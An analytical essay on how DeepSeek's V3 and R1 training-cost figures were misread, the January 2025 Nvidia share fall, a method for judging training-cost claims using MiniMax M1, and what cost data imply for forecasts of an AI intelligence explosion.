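V3 was cheaper than the trend from Llama predicted at every rate in the table. Even at 50× a year, the top of Ho's range, the result is 2.2. Five months is too short for the rate to make much difference, so the conclusion depends more on whether Llama is a fair reference.

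In the Sonnet comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was moderately cheaper than predicted if the trend is 2× a year, but cost about twice as much as predicted if the trend is 10×. The result shifts from ahead of the trend to well behind it because the interval is longer and the starting ratio is smaller. Sonnet's cost and the capability gap could each change the result by a factor of 2, so the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it. It does make an enormous lead over Anthropic unlikely, unless Sonnet cost far more than Amodei said.

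### Was V3 a breakthrough?

Epoch AI's assessment fits both results. It noted that Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and did significantly worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, so it regarded V3's gains as real. But it also guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 4× a year, it halves in six months. A leading American lab with a six-month lead over DeepSeek could then have trained a model as good as V3 in December 2024 with half the compute DeepSeek used. At 10× a year, it would have needed less than a third.

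The case for calling V3 a breakthrough is stronger if the comparison is limited to what was publicly known. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest downloadable models, and Meta had disclosed how long it took to train. V3 was probably better and took an eleventh of the GPU-hours, and DeepSeek released it with an explanation of how it was trained. For a university or small company without access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's methods, the known cost of reaching that level fell much faster than any plausible trend.

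Amodei said V3 should have drawn more attention than R1, but denied that it fundamentally changed the economics of language models. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

Press found that V3 closely matches the standard formulas, but this supports a narrower point than Amodei's. The formulas predict how much computation a model of a given size needs, not how capable it will be, so a model can fit them perfectly and still be unusually good for its cost.

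## Did investors and commentators misread the figure, and why?

Many commentators misread the figure. They took the rental value of one training run for the cost of building a frontier model, and some attached it to the wrong model. What investors believed is harder to establish, because people don't have to give a reason for selling shares. If the figure did lead them to sell Nvidia, their reasoning probably went something like this:

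1. V3 cost $6 million.
2. American companies' comparable models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.
3. Frontier AI therefore needs far less computing than companies had planned to buy.
4. Demand for AI chips will therefore fall.

### From one cheap run to fewer chips

The final training run of V3 did cost about $6 million at rental prices, but the comparison with American models is much weaker. Llama 3.1 405B cost about 11 times as much as V3 at the same rental rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet perhaps 5 times as much. Comparing V3's cost with a $1 billion budget instead makes DeepSeek seem 180 times more efficient. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure and objected only to people comparing it with "billions".

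An elevenfold saving would still greatly reduce the need for chips if companies only wanted more models as good as V3. But V3 matched models already on sale, and companies buy chips largely to build better ones. Amodei illustrates this with made-up numbers: a $1 million model solves 20% of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new technique doubles efficiency, a company can get the 40% model for $5 million. Or it can keep spending $100 million and get what used to cost $200 million, a model that would solve about 66% of the tasks if the same pattern holds. Amodei says companies choose the better model and usually respond to efficiency gains by spending more on training.

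That holds only if the extra six percentage points are worth $50 million. If customers were content with the 60% model, the company could train it for half the money and buy fewer chips. Amodei was describing how AI companies had behaved until then. He simply asserted that more intelligence would stay valuable enough for them to continue.

The argument also leaves out the chips that run finished models. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, pointed out on the day of the fall that reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they use more computing power on each question. Faster chips also shorten the wait for those answers, which matters to businesses. Cheaper training would not remove either reason to buy chips.

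### How the figure changed as people repeated it

On 26 December 2024, Andrej Karpathy wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 on "a joke of a budget (2048 GPUs for 2 months, $6M)", according to Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. He fairly clearly meant the training run, since he gave the number of GPUs, but "budget" can also mean everything a company has to spend. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called the "shockingly low training cost" the larger story about V3.

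By 27 January, the news agency AFP was reporting that DeepSeek had spent the money on "developing its model". The next day, Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, wrote that DeepSeek had developed R1 on "an alleged $6 million budget". Each writer changed the wording only a little, but within a month the rental value of V3's final run was being reported as the development cost of R1, without DeepSeek's warning that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

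R1 and its base model together cost $5.86 million, so attributing the $5.6 million figure to R1 barely changes the total. But it leads people to compare the figure with OpenAI's o1 instead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was eight months old when R1 came out, whereas OpenAI had announced o1 only four months before. A reader could easily conclude that $6 million was enough to match the newest American technique almost at once.

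That was partly true for a short time. According to Amodei, companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, so raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies that already had a strong base model could afford this. He expected the opportunity to disappear as they all scaled up.

Fintool's *One Year After DeepSeek's $600 Billion Nvidia Crash* (2026) still makes the mistake, giving "under $6 million" as the reported cost of training R1.

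Kahn's article makes a different mistake. It describes R1 as small enough to run on a laptop, which is true only of some of the small distilled models DeepSeek released with it. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An investor who believed the laptop claim had a much stronger reason to worry about data centres than the training cost gave.

### One run against whole budgets

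*Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) traces the comparison with American companies to remarks by their chief executives. Sam Altman, asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, said it had cost more. Amodei had said that models then cost about $100 million and that some in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Neither explained which costs he was including. Lyons calculates that renting 30,000 GPUs for 50 days at $3 per GPU-hour would cost $108 million, so Altman could have meant the final training run alone, but he could equally have meant a total that included experiments, data and salaries.

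American AI companies and DeepSeek both had reasons to choose the numbers they did. Lyons suggests that an American company that depends on investors benefits from quoting the largest plausible cost, which discourages competitors and helps justify the next fundraising round. DeepSeek was funding itself and had few chips, so a low figure made its engineers look good and helped it recruit more of them. Amodei's earlier talk of $100 million and $1 billion may well have encouraged the comparison he complained about in January.

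People also compared the chips DeepSeek used for one training run with a rival's entire cluster. Kahn compared the roughly 2,000 chips that trained V3 with the 100,000 in a cluster at Elon Musk's company xAI, about 50 times as many. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 Hopper chips, xAI's cluster had only twice as many, though DeepSeek's were weaker on average.

### R1's low price

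R1's public price was even more striking than V3's training cost, because OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1's output. The low price may have led people to assume that R1 was also cheap to train. Confino cites a note in which the bank Mizuho put DeepSeek's combined "training and inference costs" (inference means running a finished model) at a hundredth of those of a recent OpenAI model and a tenth of Llama 3's. A tenth of Llama 3's cost is about right for training. OpenAI had not published o1's training or inference costs, so outsiders had little besides its price on which to base an estimate.

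The price of a token covers the computing needed to produce it, plus a markup that has to pay for research, staff and profit. The ratio between two companies' prices is therefore:

price ratio = ratio of running costs × ratio of markups

For example, if o1 cost 5 times as much per token to run as R1, the difference in markups would account for the remaining factor of about 5.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real split, but markups probably explain a large part of the price gap. DeepSeek had given away R1's weights, so any cloud company could offer the model and undercut a high price. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to win customers. They added that Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was even cheaper, and that Google was unlikely to be selling at cost.

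A low running cost is poor evidence of a low training cost, because different techniques reduce each. Latent attention, for example, made V3 and R1 much cheaper to run but saved almost nothing in pre-training.

A model's price can be a poor guide to its training cost. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), DeepSeek's later model V4-Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, about an eighth of R1's launch price. Yet by the six-FLOP rule, its pre-training took about three-quarters as much arithmetic as V3's.

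The price per token isn't a reliable guide to what customers pay for a piece of work, because some models use far more tokens than others. The research firm Artificial Analysis therefore measured the average cost of a benchmark test. AsiaOne reports that this was 3 cents for V4-Flash, 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. V4-Flash also scored at least nine points lower than the leading American models on the firm's 100-point index, so part of its low price reflects lower quality.

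### The surprise that it was Chinese

Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1, and chip shares did not crash. Patel and colleagues considered the two models similar in ability, although Google had published only three test results. They blamed Google's weak marketing for the lack of interest, but also thought R1 drew attention as "a Chinese surprise". People in the field were already used to falling costs. Patel and colleagues estimated that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3 had fallen 1,200-fold.

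Amodei also saw the company's nationality as the real novelty, but he suspected the product's design mattered too. R1 showed users its whole chain of reasoning, which o1 hid, and many people enjoyed reading it.

Some of this surprise was reasonable. Investors who had assumed that only a few rich American companies could build such models learned from R1 that they were wrong. That news about competition would have been just as important if V3's final run had cost $50 million. But investors and commentators erred if they took their surprise as a measure of how fast costs had fallen.

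### Why early corrections made no difference

DeepSeek published the first correction itself, as a caveat alongside the figure. In early January, Nathan Lambert added a longer one on Interconnects. He guessed that the experiments behind V3's pre-training had used two to four times as much computing as the reported run. To show how much work can go into a model before its final version, he mentioned that his own team had trained about 1,000 models to find the post-training method for Tülu 3.

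Lambert also noted that V3's paper listed 139 technical authors, and guessed that DeepSeek cost nearly $500 million a year to run. The leaked finances for 2025 suggest that this was too high, but it was a better estimate than $6 million of what such a company costs to run. He had originally written only that "the cited numbers are not yet true". After a reader commented, he added a note saying that DeepSeek had been open about what it left out, and that he mainly meant the public's reaction.

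None of this could have prevented the fall by correcting Nvidia's share price in early January, because the shares were rising and their price did not yet reflect the mistake. Lambert was writing for people who followed AI closely, and most investors probably hadn't heard of V3. When DeepSeek became general news over the weekend of 25 January, these investors saw the figure in short reports and social media posts rather than in a technical paper that included the caveat.

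Investors who knew the correction might still have sold. An investor who expected others to panic could gain by selling first. Another might have accepted that V3's full cost was many times $6 million and still worried about a capable free competitor. Many investors were also buying. Fintool reports that 819 million Nvidia shares were bought and sold on Monday, compared with 235 million on Friday.

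More corrections followed within days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the claim about V3's cost "misleading" because it excluded research and experiments. On 31 January, after the largest market loss, Patel and colleagues compared the claim to mistaking the cost of one part for the cost of the whole product.

### The Jevons argument

Even if the earlier claims in the pessimistic argument are true, cheaper AI does not necessarily mean fewer chips. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that total coal consumption tended to rise when engines used coal more efficiently. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI on the day of the fall. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wrote that the markets were wrong and that making computing dramatically cheaper "will expand the market for it".

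A larger market is not enough to save chip sales, though. Total computing is the number of uses multiplied by the computing per use, so use has to grow faster than the computing per use falls. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. In a simple model where elasticity stays constant:

growth in use = (factor by which price falls) ^ elasticity

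Suppose each use needs a tenth as much computing and the price falls to a tenth as well:

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total computing compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.3× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

The market expands in all three cases, as Gelsinger predicted, but demand for computing grows only if the elasticity is above 1.

Kahn gave some reasons to expect a high elasticity. Many large organisations had held back because AI models, especially reasoning models, were too expensive to earn a return. At R1's price, they could use a reasoning model in many more of their processes. Customers could also spend the savings on longer reasoning to get better answers. These reasons are plausible, but they don't provide the numerical estimate of elasticity that the argument requires.

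If a company lowers its price by accepting a smaller margin, each answer still needs as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises total computing, even at an elasticity of 0.5. The more R1's low price came from a smaller margin, the less reason there was to expect demand for chips to fall.

Patel and colleagues called the Jevons argument "overhyped" but closer to reality than the idea that the world now had too many chips. They said DeepSeek's models had already created enough demand to affect the prices of H100s and the newer H200s. They were writing only 11 days after R1's release, when millions of people were trying the new chatbot, so the effect on prices shows little about long-term demand.

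### What happened to Nvidia afterwards

The big technology companies kept to their spending plans. In early February 2025, Alphabet announced capital expenditure of $75 billion for the year. By January 2026, according to Fintool, analysts expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $475 billion in total in 2026. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending reportedly rose steeply too.

Most of this money went on the kind of equipment that investors had feared companies would stop buying. Nvidia's reported revenue rose from $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 to $115.8 billion in the same quarter a year later, of which data centres supplied $107.6 billion. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that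 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter.

The pessimistic argument was plainly wrong about chip sales over the next two years, but that doesn't prove the Jevons argument was right. AI models also improved enormously over the same period, and people would have used better models more even at constant prices. Nobody can observe how many chips Nvidia would have sold if models had improved without becoming cheaper.

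Nvidia's share price recovered quickly at first. Fintool dates most of the recovery to before mid-February 2025, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Ehsan's *Nvidia Took Back the World’s Biggest Company Title From Apple* (2026) reports that it was again the world's most valuable company on 3 November 2026. Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later it had dropped to fourth place, behind Alphabet. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) gives a share price of $127.16 after the November results.

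| Date | Nvidia share price | Compared with 24 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | $142.62 | |
| 27 January 2025 | $118.42 | −17% |
| 27 January 2026 | $188.52 | +32% |
| November 2026, after results | $127.16 | −11% |

Cheap training had little to do with the later fall. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) attributes it mainly to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an investigation by the company's board. But the fall shows why the later share price is a poor way to judge what investors did in January 2025, because selling at $142.62 looked like a mistake a year later and rather lucky ten months after that.

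### Why a good outcome doesn't settle the matter

Nvidia's soaring revenue is better evidence against the pessimists than its share price, but it doesn't prove that selling was irrational. A share price reflects many possible futures, weighted by how likely investors think they are. Suppose that in one of those futures, cheap AI halves Nvidia's value. If DeepSeek's news raised the probability of that future by 34 percentage points, the price should fall by:

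0.34 × 50% = 17%

Even if investors had been exactly right that Nvidia had about a one-in-three chance of doing badly, it would still have prospered about two times out of three, so one good outcome can't show that they misjudged the odds.

The 34-point fall came a month after the figure was published and a week after a model was released. It is hard to justify by V3's training cost alone, because that cost was close to what Amodei's trend predicted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But investors in January 2025 had other worries, some of which better justify the fall.

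### The best case for selling

Nvidia was expensive. It had been trading at nearly 60 times its earnings, a price that makes sense only if profits grow for many years. A standard formula shows how sensitive such a price is. If a company pays out all its earnings and they grow at a constant rate forever, then:

price ÷ next year's earnings = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A ratio of 60 implies that the required return exceeds the growth rate by only 1.67 percentage points. Raising that gap to 2.01 points cuts the price by 17%. This calculation shows that investors needed to lower their long-term expectations only slightly to produce a very large loss, but it isn't a valuation of Nvidia, because no company grows at a constant rate forever.

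Investors also had reason to worry about Nvidia's margins. Kahn wrote that Nvidia designed its most advanced chips mainly for training the largest models, and that it had a smaller advantage in running them. AMD and the start-up Groq said their chips ran some AI applications faster and with less power, and Google and Amazon were designing their own chips. If cheap models shifted spending from training models to running them, total demand for chips could rise while Nvidia faced more competition.

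At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia keeps $75 of every $100 in sales after direct costs. If competition forced it to cut prices by 20%, it would take in $80 for the same chips and keep $55. It would then have to sell 36% more chips to make the same gross profit. The Jevons argument is about how much computing people use, so it doesn't rule out lower margins. Kahn nevertheless expected Nvidia to keep most of its business because its chips could run models as well as train them, and because so many developers relied on its software.

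Investors also had new doubts about who would profit from AI. Nvidia's customers were spending billions, expecting to earn it back from models that others couldn't match. DeepSeek was giving away a model about as good as o1, which threatened those earnings and therefore the money for future chips. Zhao's finding that AI's users gained while its suppliers lost fits this concern. As Confino put it, it is rational for investors to sell when they learn something that could overturn their assumptions.

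### "Baffling" and "massive overreaction"

Amodei called the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and said R1 was clearly not bad for Nvidia. He argued that companies reinvest their savings, which is a good answer to the claim that they would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's later sales are consistent with it. His argument doesn't address Nvidia's margins or its high valuation.

He also had a stake in the question, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises billions from investors who need to believe that expensive training will pay off. Export controls make more sense if chips remain decisive, and he wrote in the same footnote that his main goal was to defend those controls. But he was generous about DeepSeek's engineering.

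Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a massive overreaction" at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. His criticism a year earlier was narrower. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost". This was correct, and DeepSeek had already said that its figure covered only that round.

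Hassabis also claimed that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models relative to its performance, adding, "We just don’t talk about it very much." He gave no figures, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. His company was defending a $75 billion spending plan at the time and had a strong incentive to present DeepSeek as unexceptional. Nadella was in a similar position when he invoked the Jevons paradox, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and a major buyer of chips.

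Amodei's and Hassabis's interests don't make them wrong. Amodei was right to be puzzled if he meant the reaction to the training cost, which gave investors little reason to expect weaker chip sales. He had less reason to be puzzled by the fall as a whole, because Nvidia's share price depended so much on distant profits. Hassabis made the stronger claim that investors had massively overreacted, but he made it after a year in which spending had kept rising and Nvidia's shares had more than recovered. Investors couldn't have known that at the time of the fall, so he would have needed to show how likely they should have thought the bad outcome was then.

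## How should a training-cost claim be read as evidence of algorithmic progress?

In June 2025, five months after R1, the Shanghai company MiniMax released a reasoning model called M1 and reported a training cost of $534,700. Sternlicht (2025), in *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, compared this with the $100 million or more that experts thought GPT-4o had cost, nearly 200 times as much. Nvidia's shares barely moved, unlike in January. Working through the claim in six steps gives a very different ratio.

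### 1. Establish what the sum covers

The most common error is to mistake the cost of one training stage for the cost of the whole model. Readers can avoid it by checking the number in the developer's own paper. For example, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives $534,700 as the cost of renting 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks for the model's "full RL training", which covers only reinforcement learning.

M1 began as MiniMax-Text-01, which MiniMax described in *MiniMax-01* (2025). The company pre-trained Text-01 on 11.4 trillion tokens and then on about 0.36 trillion more in long passages. To make M1, the company trained the model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on worked examples before starting the reinforcement learning. The $534,700 covers none of this earlier training, so it is the same kind of figure as DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1.

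### 2. Convert dollars into GPU-hours and FLOP

Converting a training cost from dollars to GPU-hours removes the effect of rents and chip prices, which can lower the cost without any algorithmic progress. Converting it to FLOP also removes the effects of chip speed and utilisation.

Running 512 chips for 21 days takes 258,000 GPU-hours, so MiniMax's sum implies a rent of about $2.07 an hour. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, and the six-FLOP rule gives the arithmetic for the stages that the sum leaves out:

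| Stage | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 11.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 0.36 trillion | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.1 million |
| Further pre-training for M1 | 7.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million |
| Reinforcement learning | not reported | about 0.02 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 million |
| Total | | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 million |

The GPU-hours for the first three stages are estimated by assuming that MiniMax's chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did in pre-training V3. The FLOP for reinforcement learning are estimated by assuming the much lower speed of R1-Zero's training.

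At $2 an hour, 4.6 million GPU-hours cost about $9 million. That is probably near the minimum, because it is based on V3's chip speed, which is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for MiniMax. If utilisation were 15%, the bottom of their range, training would take about 10 million GPU-hours and cost about $20 million. M1's final training therefore cost roughly 17 to 38 times the headline figure.

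Reinforcement learning made up 3% to 6% of that cost but only about 0.3% of the arithmetic, because chips do arithmetic much more slowly while a model generates answers. FLOP are therefore a better unit than GPU-hours for comparing algorithms, although GPU-hours are better for comparing costs.

### 3. Choose a fair reference model

Almost any model looks cheap beside an old or wasteful one, so its training cost should be compared with that of a model with similar abilities from about the same time, and both costs should cover the same stages.

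GPT-4o is a poor reference for M1. It came out 13 months earlier and isn't a reasoning model. OpenAI has never published its training cost, so nobody outside the company knows what the $100 million estimate ought to include. R1 is a much better choice because DeepSeek trained it on the same type of chip, released it only five months before M1 and eventually published the GPU-hours for each stage. Its test scores are also similar:

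| Test | R1 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 18.5% |

M1 took more compute to train than R1. Its reinforcement learning alone took about 258,000 GPU-hours, while all of R1's additional training took 147,000. Counting every stage from the start of pre-training, M1 took 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.6 times R1's total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

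### 4. Allow for the expected trend

Skipping this step makes ordinary progress look like a breakthrough. The excess-efficiency formula used earlier for V3 makes the allowance. At Amodei's rate of 4× a year, a developer should need about 1.8 times less compute after five months. Treating M1 and R1 as equally capable:

(3.3 ÷ 5.3) ÷ (1 × 1.8) ≈ 0.35

M1 therefore took nearly three times as much compute as the trend from R1 predicted. This comparison is a little unfair to MiniMax, which had already used about 60% of M1's compute by the time R1 came out in January 2025. Without adjusting for the trend, the result is 0.62.

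### 5. Adjust for distillation and for training aimed at benchmarks

Both can raise a model's scores without adding many GPU-hours, so a reader who ignores them may credit the developer with too much efficiency.

Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation can let developers reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. The saving varies greatly by test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test.

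As with DeepSeek's models, anyone measuring progress should include the saving from distillation for catch-up progress but divide it out for progress at the frontier. If a model seems three times as efficient as the trend predicts, but distillation reduced its training cost by a factor of three, the developer was only on trend by the frontier measure.

MiniMax reports that it avoided synthetic data in M1's further pre-training. But it judged M1's replies to open-ended questions against answers from "various internal and external models", and used an unnamed strong reasoning model to select mathematics problems of suitable difficulty. Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges with Claude came eight months after M1's release, so it is weak evidence about M1.

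The effect of benchmarks is easier to see. MiniMax trained M1 with reinforcement learning on nearly 50,000 competition-level mathematics problems, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand software tasks modelled on SWE-bench. The company removed problems that overlapped with common mathematics tests, but the training still favoured the skills those tests measure. M1 beat R1 in these areas and did much worse at recalling facts. If R1 is better overall by as much as a doubling of compute would bring, the result falls from 0.35 to about 0.18.

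### 6. State a range

The answer for M1 depends mainly on two guesses, the trend and the capability gap, so a range is more informative than a single number. If the trend allowance varies from none to 10× a year, and M1 could be better or worse than R1 by the equivalent of a doubling of compute, the result lies between 0.1 and 1.2, far below 200. M1 was probably behind the trend and at best slightly ahead of it.

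### What MiniMax spent on research

MiniMax later disclosed that it spent $140.6 million on research compute in 2024, about 260 times the headline training cost of its M1 model. Denain and Wu mistakenly assign that sum to the year ending in September 2025. MiniMax spent $103.1 million in the first nine months of 2024 and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, so the total for the year to September 2025 is about $180 million. Using that total would lower Denain and Wu's estimate of the share spent on final runs from 22.6% to about 18%.

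| Sum | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| $534,700 for M1's reinforcement learning | the cost of repeating that stage with the base model, data and method in hand | the cost of M1, or of finding the method |
| $9 million to $20 million for all of M1's final training | the cost of repeating the whole recipe | the cost of earlier experiments and failed runs |
| $141 million for research compute in 2024 | how much computing the company used to develop its models that year | the cost or efficiency of any one model |

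Calling $141 million the true cost of M1 would be just as wrong. MiniMax spent that money before M1's reinforcement learning, and some of it paid for work on video and speech models. The sum also doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability, so it can't go into the formula.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that total research and development expenses, including staff, rose from $189.0 million to $252.8 million in 2025, the same year the company announced a cheap run. The company attributes the rise mainly to renting more computing for training. It also cites improved research "efficiency", because revenue grew by 159% and research expenses by only 34%. But revenue can grow because a company finds more customers, so this kind of efficiency is weak evidence of algorithmic progress.

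### When a bad headline hides a real gain

MiniMax did make algorithmic progress, even though the factor of 200 disappears. In its paper, it compared reinforcement learning methods using the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model and the same mathematics problems. MiniMax's new method, CISPO, matched an existing method, DAPO, on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. It also did better than GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1.

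GRPO keeps training stable by excluding tokens whose probability has already changed a lot. MiniMax found that the excluded tokens often included rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which tend to appear where a model revises its reasoning. CISPO limits the influence of such tokens but still uses them in training.

This is better evidence of algorithmic progress than the $534,700 because each method used the same model and data, but it covers only one model and one test. The saving for M1 as a whole was also small. If the reinforcement learning had taken twice as long, M1's final training would have cost about $9.7 million instead of $9.1 million. The same improvement would matter much more to a developer that spends most of its compute on reinforcement learning.

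A comparison of training costs also misses one of M1's advantages. Most of its layers use a form of attention that needs less computation, and MiniMax calculates that M1 uses about a quarter of the FLOP that R1 does to generate 100,000 tokens. MiniMax also said that the reinforcement learning had cost "an order of magnitude less than initially anticipated", but that compares the cost only with the company's own forecast.

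An omission distorts a comparison when it affects one side more than the other. Some critics of DeepSeek were right that the $5.576 million left out earlier research, but that doesn't explain why V3 needed only an eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta's figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours left out earlier research too.

### Level and rate

Some people took DeepSeek's low training cost as a sign that AI progress was speeding up. The extreme form of this idea is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster.

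One cheap model can't show that this is happening. Its cost gives the level of efficiency at one date. Comparing two models of equal ability gives a rate of progress, and detecting a change in the rate takes at least three. In this invented example, two fields start from the same point, and the table gives the GPU-hours needed to reach one fixed level of ability:

| | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
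|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After 1 year | 250,000 (4× fewer) | 250,000 (4× fewer) |
| After 2 years | 62,500 (4× fewer) | 41,700 (6× fewer) |
| After 3 years | 15,600 (4× fewer) | 4,600 (9× fewer) |

After one year, the two fields look identical. By the third, the yearly saving in the accelerating field has grown from 4× to 9×, an increase of 2.25 times. Measuring that increase requires four cost estimates, two for the first year and two for the third. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the errors are independent:

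combined error = 2^√4 = 4

The measured change could then be anywhere from 0.56× to 9×, and the low end would look like a clear slowdown. If each estimate were accurate to within a factor of 1.2, the range would be 1.6× to 3.2×, and the acceleration would be obvious. A jump from 4× to 100× a year would be detectable even with the larger errors.

Real estimates are often uncertain by more than a factor of 2. Uncertainty about MiniMax's utilisation alone makes the highest estimate of M1's GPU-hours slightly more than twice the lowest, and how M1's abilities compare with R1's is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that the error ranges of published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Data this uncertain could reveal a very large acceleration, but a doubling of the rate could easily go unnoticed.

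Even a clear acceleration would not show what caused it. Gundlach and colleagues note that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1× a year, and that some methods save more compute at larger scale. If budgets grew faster, measured efficiency could improve faster too, even if AI systems did none of the research. Showing that AI was responsible would also require evidence of how much research it was doing.

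### How cost data affect forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Forecasters often summarise the feedback between research and efficiency with a number called r. If doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then r measures the returns to research. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of total research effort then takes longer or shorter than the one before:

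time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1 − r)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last at r = 1.5, but 1.4 times as long at r = 0.5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but cautions that they rely on limited data and simplified models.

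Estimates of r depend on how fast efficiency has improved, so exaggerated savings in training costs make an explosion seem more likely. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that some earlier estimates assumed progress of 3× a year, and that his own guess of 10× would raise them considerably. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs instead of research, the estimates are too high. After weighing both corrections, Ho considered an explosion less likely than before but still possible. He put the chance of efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a single year at about 15%.

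V3's low training cost is not direct evidence about whether AI can do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each chip can do more AI research work, and AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. V3 matched the capabilities of existing models, so it is no evidence of the second effect. Its training cost is only indirect evidence of the first, because the number of AI systems a company can put to work on research depends on what a model costs to run.

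### Research compute could limit an explosion

A software-only intelligence explosion would have to happen without a large increase in the number of chips, yet AI systems doing research would need chips to run their experiments as well as themselves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of research compute. Labour substitutes easily for compute in the paper's main model, but hardly at all in an alternative that allows for experiments growing along with the largest models.

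Suppose every useful experiment takes 10 weeks of a researcher's time and 100,000 GPU-hours. If the chips are already fully in use, adding a hundred times as many AI researchers would not allow any more experiments of that size. The researchers could, however, choose better experiments or find ways to make them smaller.

Spending patterns suggest that experiments matter a lot. Final training runs used less than half of research compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu studied, including two Chinese companies that could copy much from the leaders. But a company with plenty of chips may run more experiments than it needs.

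Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute reported in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and V3, and found that many had needed very little. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s. A quarter took negligible arithmetic to develop because they are faster ways of doing the same calculations.

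But the innovations don't all contribute equally. Josephson's team combined three methods that work at small scale and saved about 3.5×, while the Transformer saves 10 to 50× or more at large scale. Barnett also counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing on large models. For innovations that needed a significant amount of arithmetic, the amount needed grew about 2.5× a year.

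Cheaper training could ease the shortage. If training a model as capable as V3 takes a tenth as many GPU-hours, so does an experiment on such a model. This helps only while experiments at that level remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on ever-larger models, those tests will use up the saving.

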